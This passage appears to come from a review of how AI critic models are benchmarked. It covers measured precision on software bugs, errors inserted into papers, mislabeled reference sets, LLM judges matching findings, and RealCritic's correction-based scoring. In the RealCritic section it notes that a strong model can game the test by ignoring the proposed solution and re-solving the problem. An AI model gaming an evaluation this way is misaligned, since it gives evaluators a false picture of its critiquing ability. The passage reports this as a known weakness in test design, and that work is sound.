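Here about 85% of all findings were real, but only about 8% of the real ones were in the reference set, so measured precision was about 0.85 × 0.08, or 7%. Maintainers were still fixing old bugs when the 18 months ended, and Paina and colleagues estimate that even a critic that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

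Maintainers wouldn't necessarily want to read all these findings, even at 85% precision. At the current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs the agents reported would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Maintainers may not know about them, or may not think them worth fixing. So the 85% figure probably overstates how many findings are useful, although the 7% figure understates how many are true.

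The agents also found different kinds of problems from the ones maintainers fixed. Local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle some kind of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. People often discover these failures by using the program, which may be why they fix more of them, while a critic that only reads code has to think of the missing input first.

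### Errors in the tests themselves

GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors inserted into papers, while the best code critics found about a third of the defects in software changes and a fifth of the bugs in whole projects. The inserted errors may be easier to find because a language model wrote them, whereas people wrote the bugs in the CriticGPT experiments. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a language model may favor mistakes that other language models easily notice. The figures alone don't show that inserted errors are easier to find, because the models, the tasks and the amount of material also differ.

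Some inserted errors may also not be real errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the errors they inserted and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If the whole set is similar, a critic that found every real error and nothing else would score between about 83% and 95%. The doubtful cases were mostly numerical edits and claims about results, so the low detection rate for mathematical edits may partly reflect bad test items.

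Natural bugs can be mislabeled too. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their reference bugs by hand and rejected 12. An agent had rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six were on both lists. The researchers kept the full set because they couldn't reliably tell which bugs to remove. Wrong labels also affected the proof benchmarks and the short programs that Farrag audited.

The result can also depend on which flaws are included. Pereira and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to discard bugs that it classified as impossible for a careful reviewer to prevent. This filter seems fair, but it may also remove bugs that a person would catch and a language model would not.

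A language model usually decides whether a finding matches a known flaw, and it can be too generous or too strict. GPT-5-mini with rereading had a detection rate of 28% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and 37% when GPT-5.4 was. Three experienced developers also struggled to agree on these labels, with any two of them giving the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments.

Judges can match findings much more reliably when they are asked a more precise question. In *PROBE*, the judge decided whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. On findings that experts had already matched, it identified about 98% of the true matches, and about 99% of the matches it reported were right. Pereira and colleagues asked more loosely whether the comment "identifies or relates to the same issue". Their judges still largely agreed on how to rank the critics, so a team can use such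 a benchmark to choose between critics if it uses the same judge for all of them.

### Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluates critics without any matching. It gives a critic a problem and a proposed solution, and the critic writes a critique and then a corrected solution. The critic gets credit only if the corrected answer is right, so it gets none if it invents an error in a correct solution and changes the answer.

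Tang and colleagues developed this because an older benchmark, CriticBench, gives credit to any critique with the correct verdict on whether the solution is right. They had people grade critiques from CriticBench.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

In this sample, 68% of critiques with the right verdict were good, compared with 78% of those with the wrong verdict, so a right verdict was not a sign of a good critique.

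*RealCritic* contains 2,093 mathematics and multiple-choice problems. Its results are old, but they show why it is useful to measure whether critiques improve answers. Of the models compared, only OpenAI's o1-mini improved its answers by critiquing its own work, and some others got worse. A test that checked only whether the critiques sounded reasonable could have missed this.

A strong model can get around this method by ignoring the proposed solution and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. A stricter test would give the critique to a separate, weaker model and see whether that model could correct the solution. The method can also underrate a critic that identifies the error correctly but then makes a mistake in the correction.

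The correction also has to be checkable. It can be checked when a problem has one right answer, but there is no such test for a paper whose experiment doesn't support its conclusion. In programming, the result depends on how strict the tests are. In Farrag's experiment, 93.1% of fixes for buggy programs passed overall, but only 85.1% passed on the programs with the strictest tests, so some fixes that pass ordinary tests are probably still wrong.

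### Critics compared with judges

None of these studies had a judge score the same papers or code on a rubric. Nguyen and colleagues compared review systems with one another, as did Pereira and colleagues. The judges in *CR-Bench-v2* graded the critics' comments, not the code. *PROBE* compared agents with maintainers, c-CRAB compared tools with human reviewers, and *RealCritic* compared critics with one another. These studies show how many flaws critics find, but not how many of those a judge with a good rubric would also find.

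Farrag's experiment comes closest, because the same models reviewed each program twice, once giving only a verdict, like a judge without a rubric, and once adding an explanation and a fix. Two other models rated 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs as identifying the real bug. But the reviewing models caught nearly every buggy program when they gave only a verdict, so the longer review could catch few more. A difference in detection would be easier to see on long papers and large code changes, where even the best critics miss many flaws.
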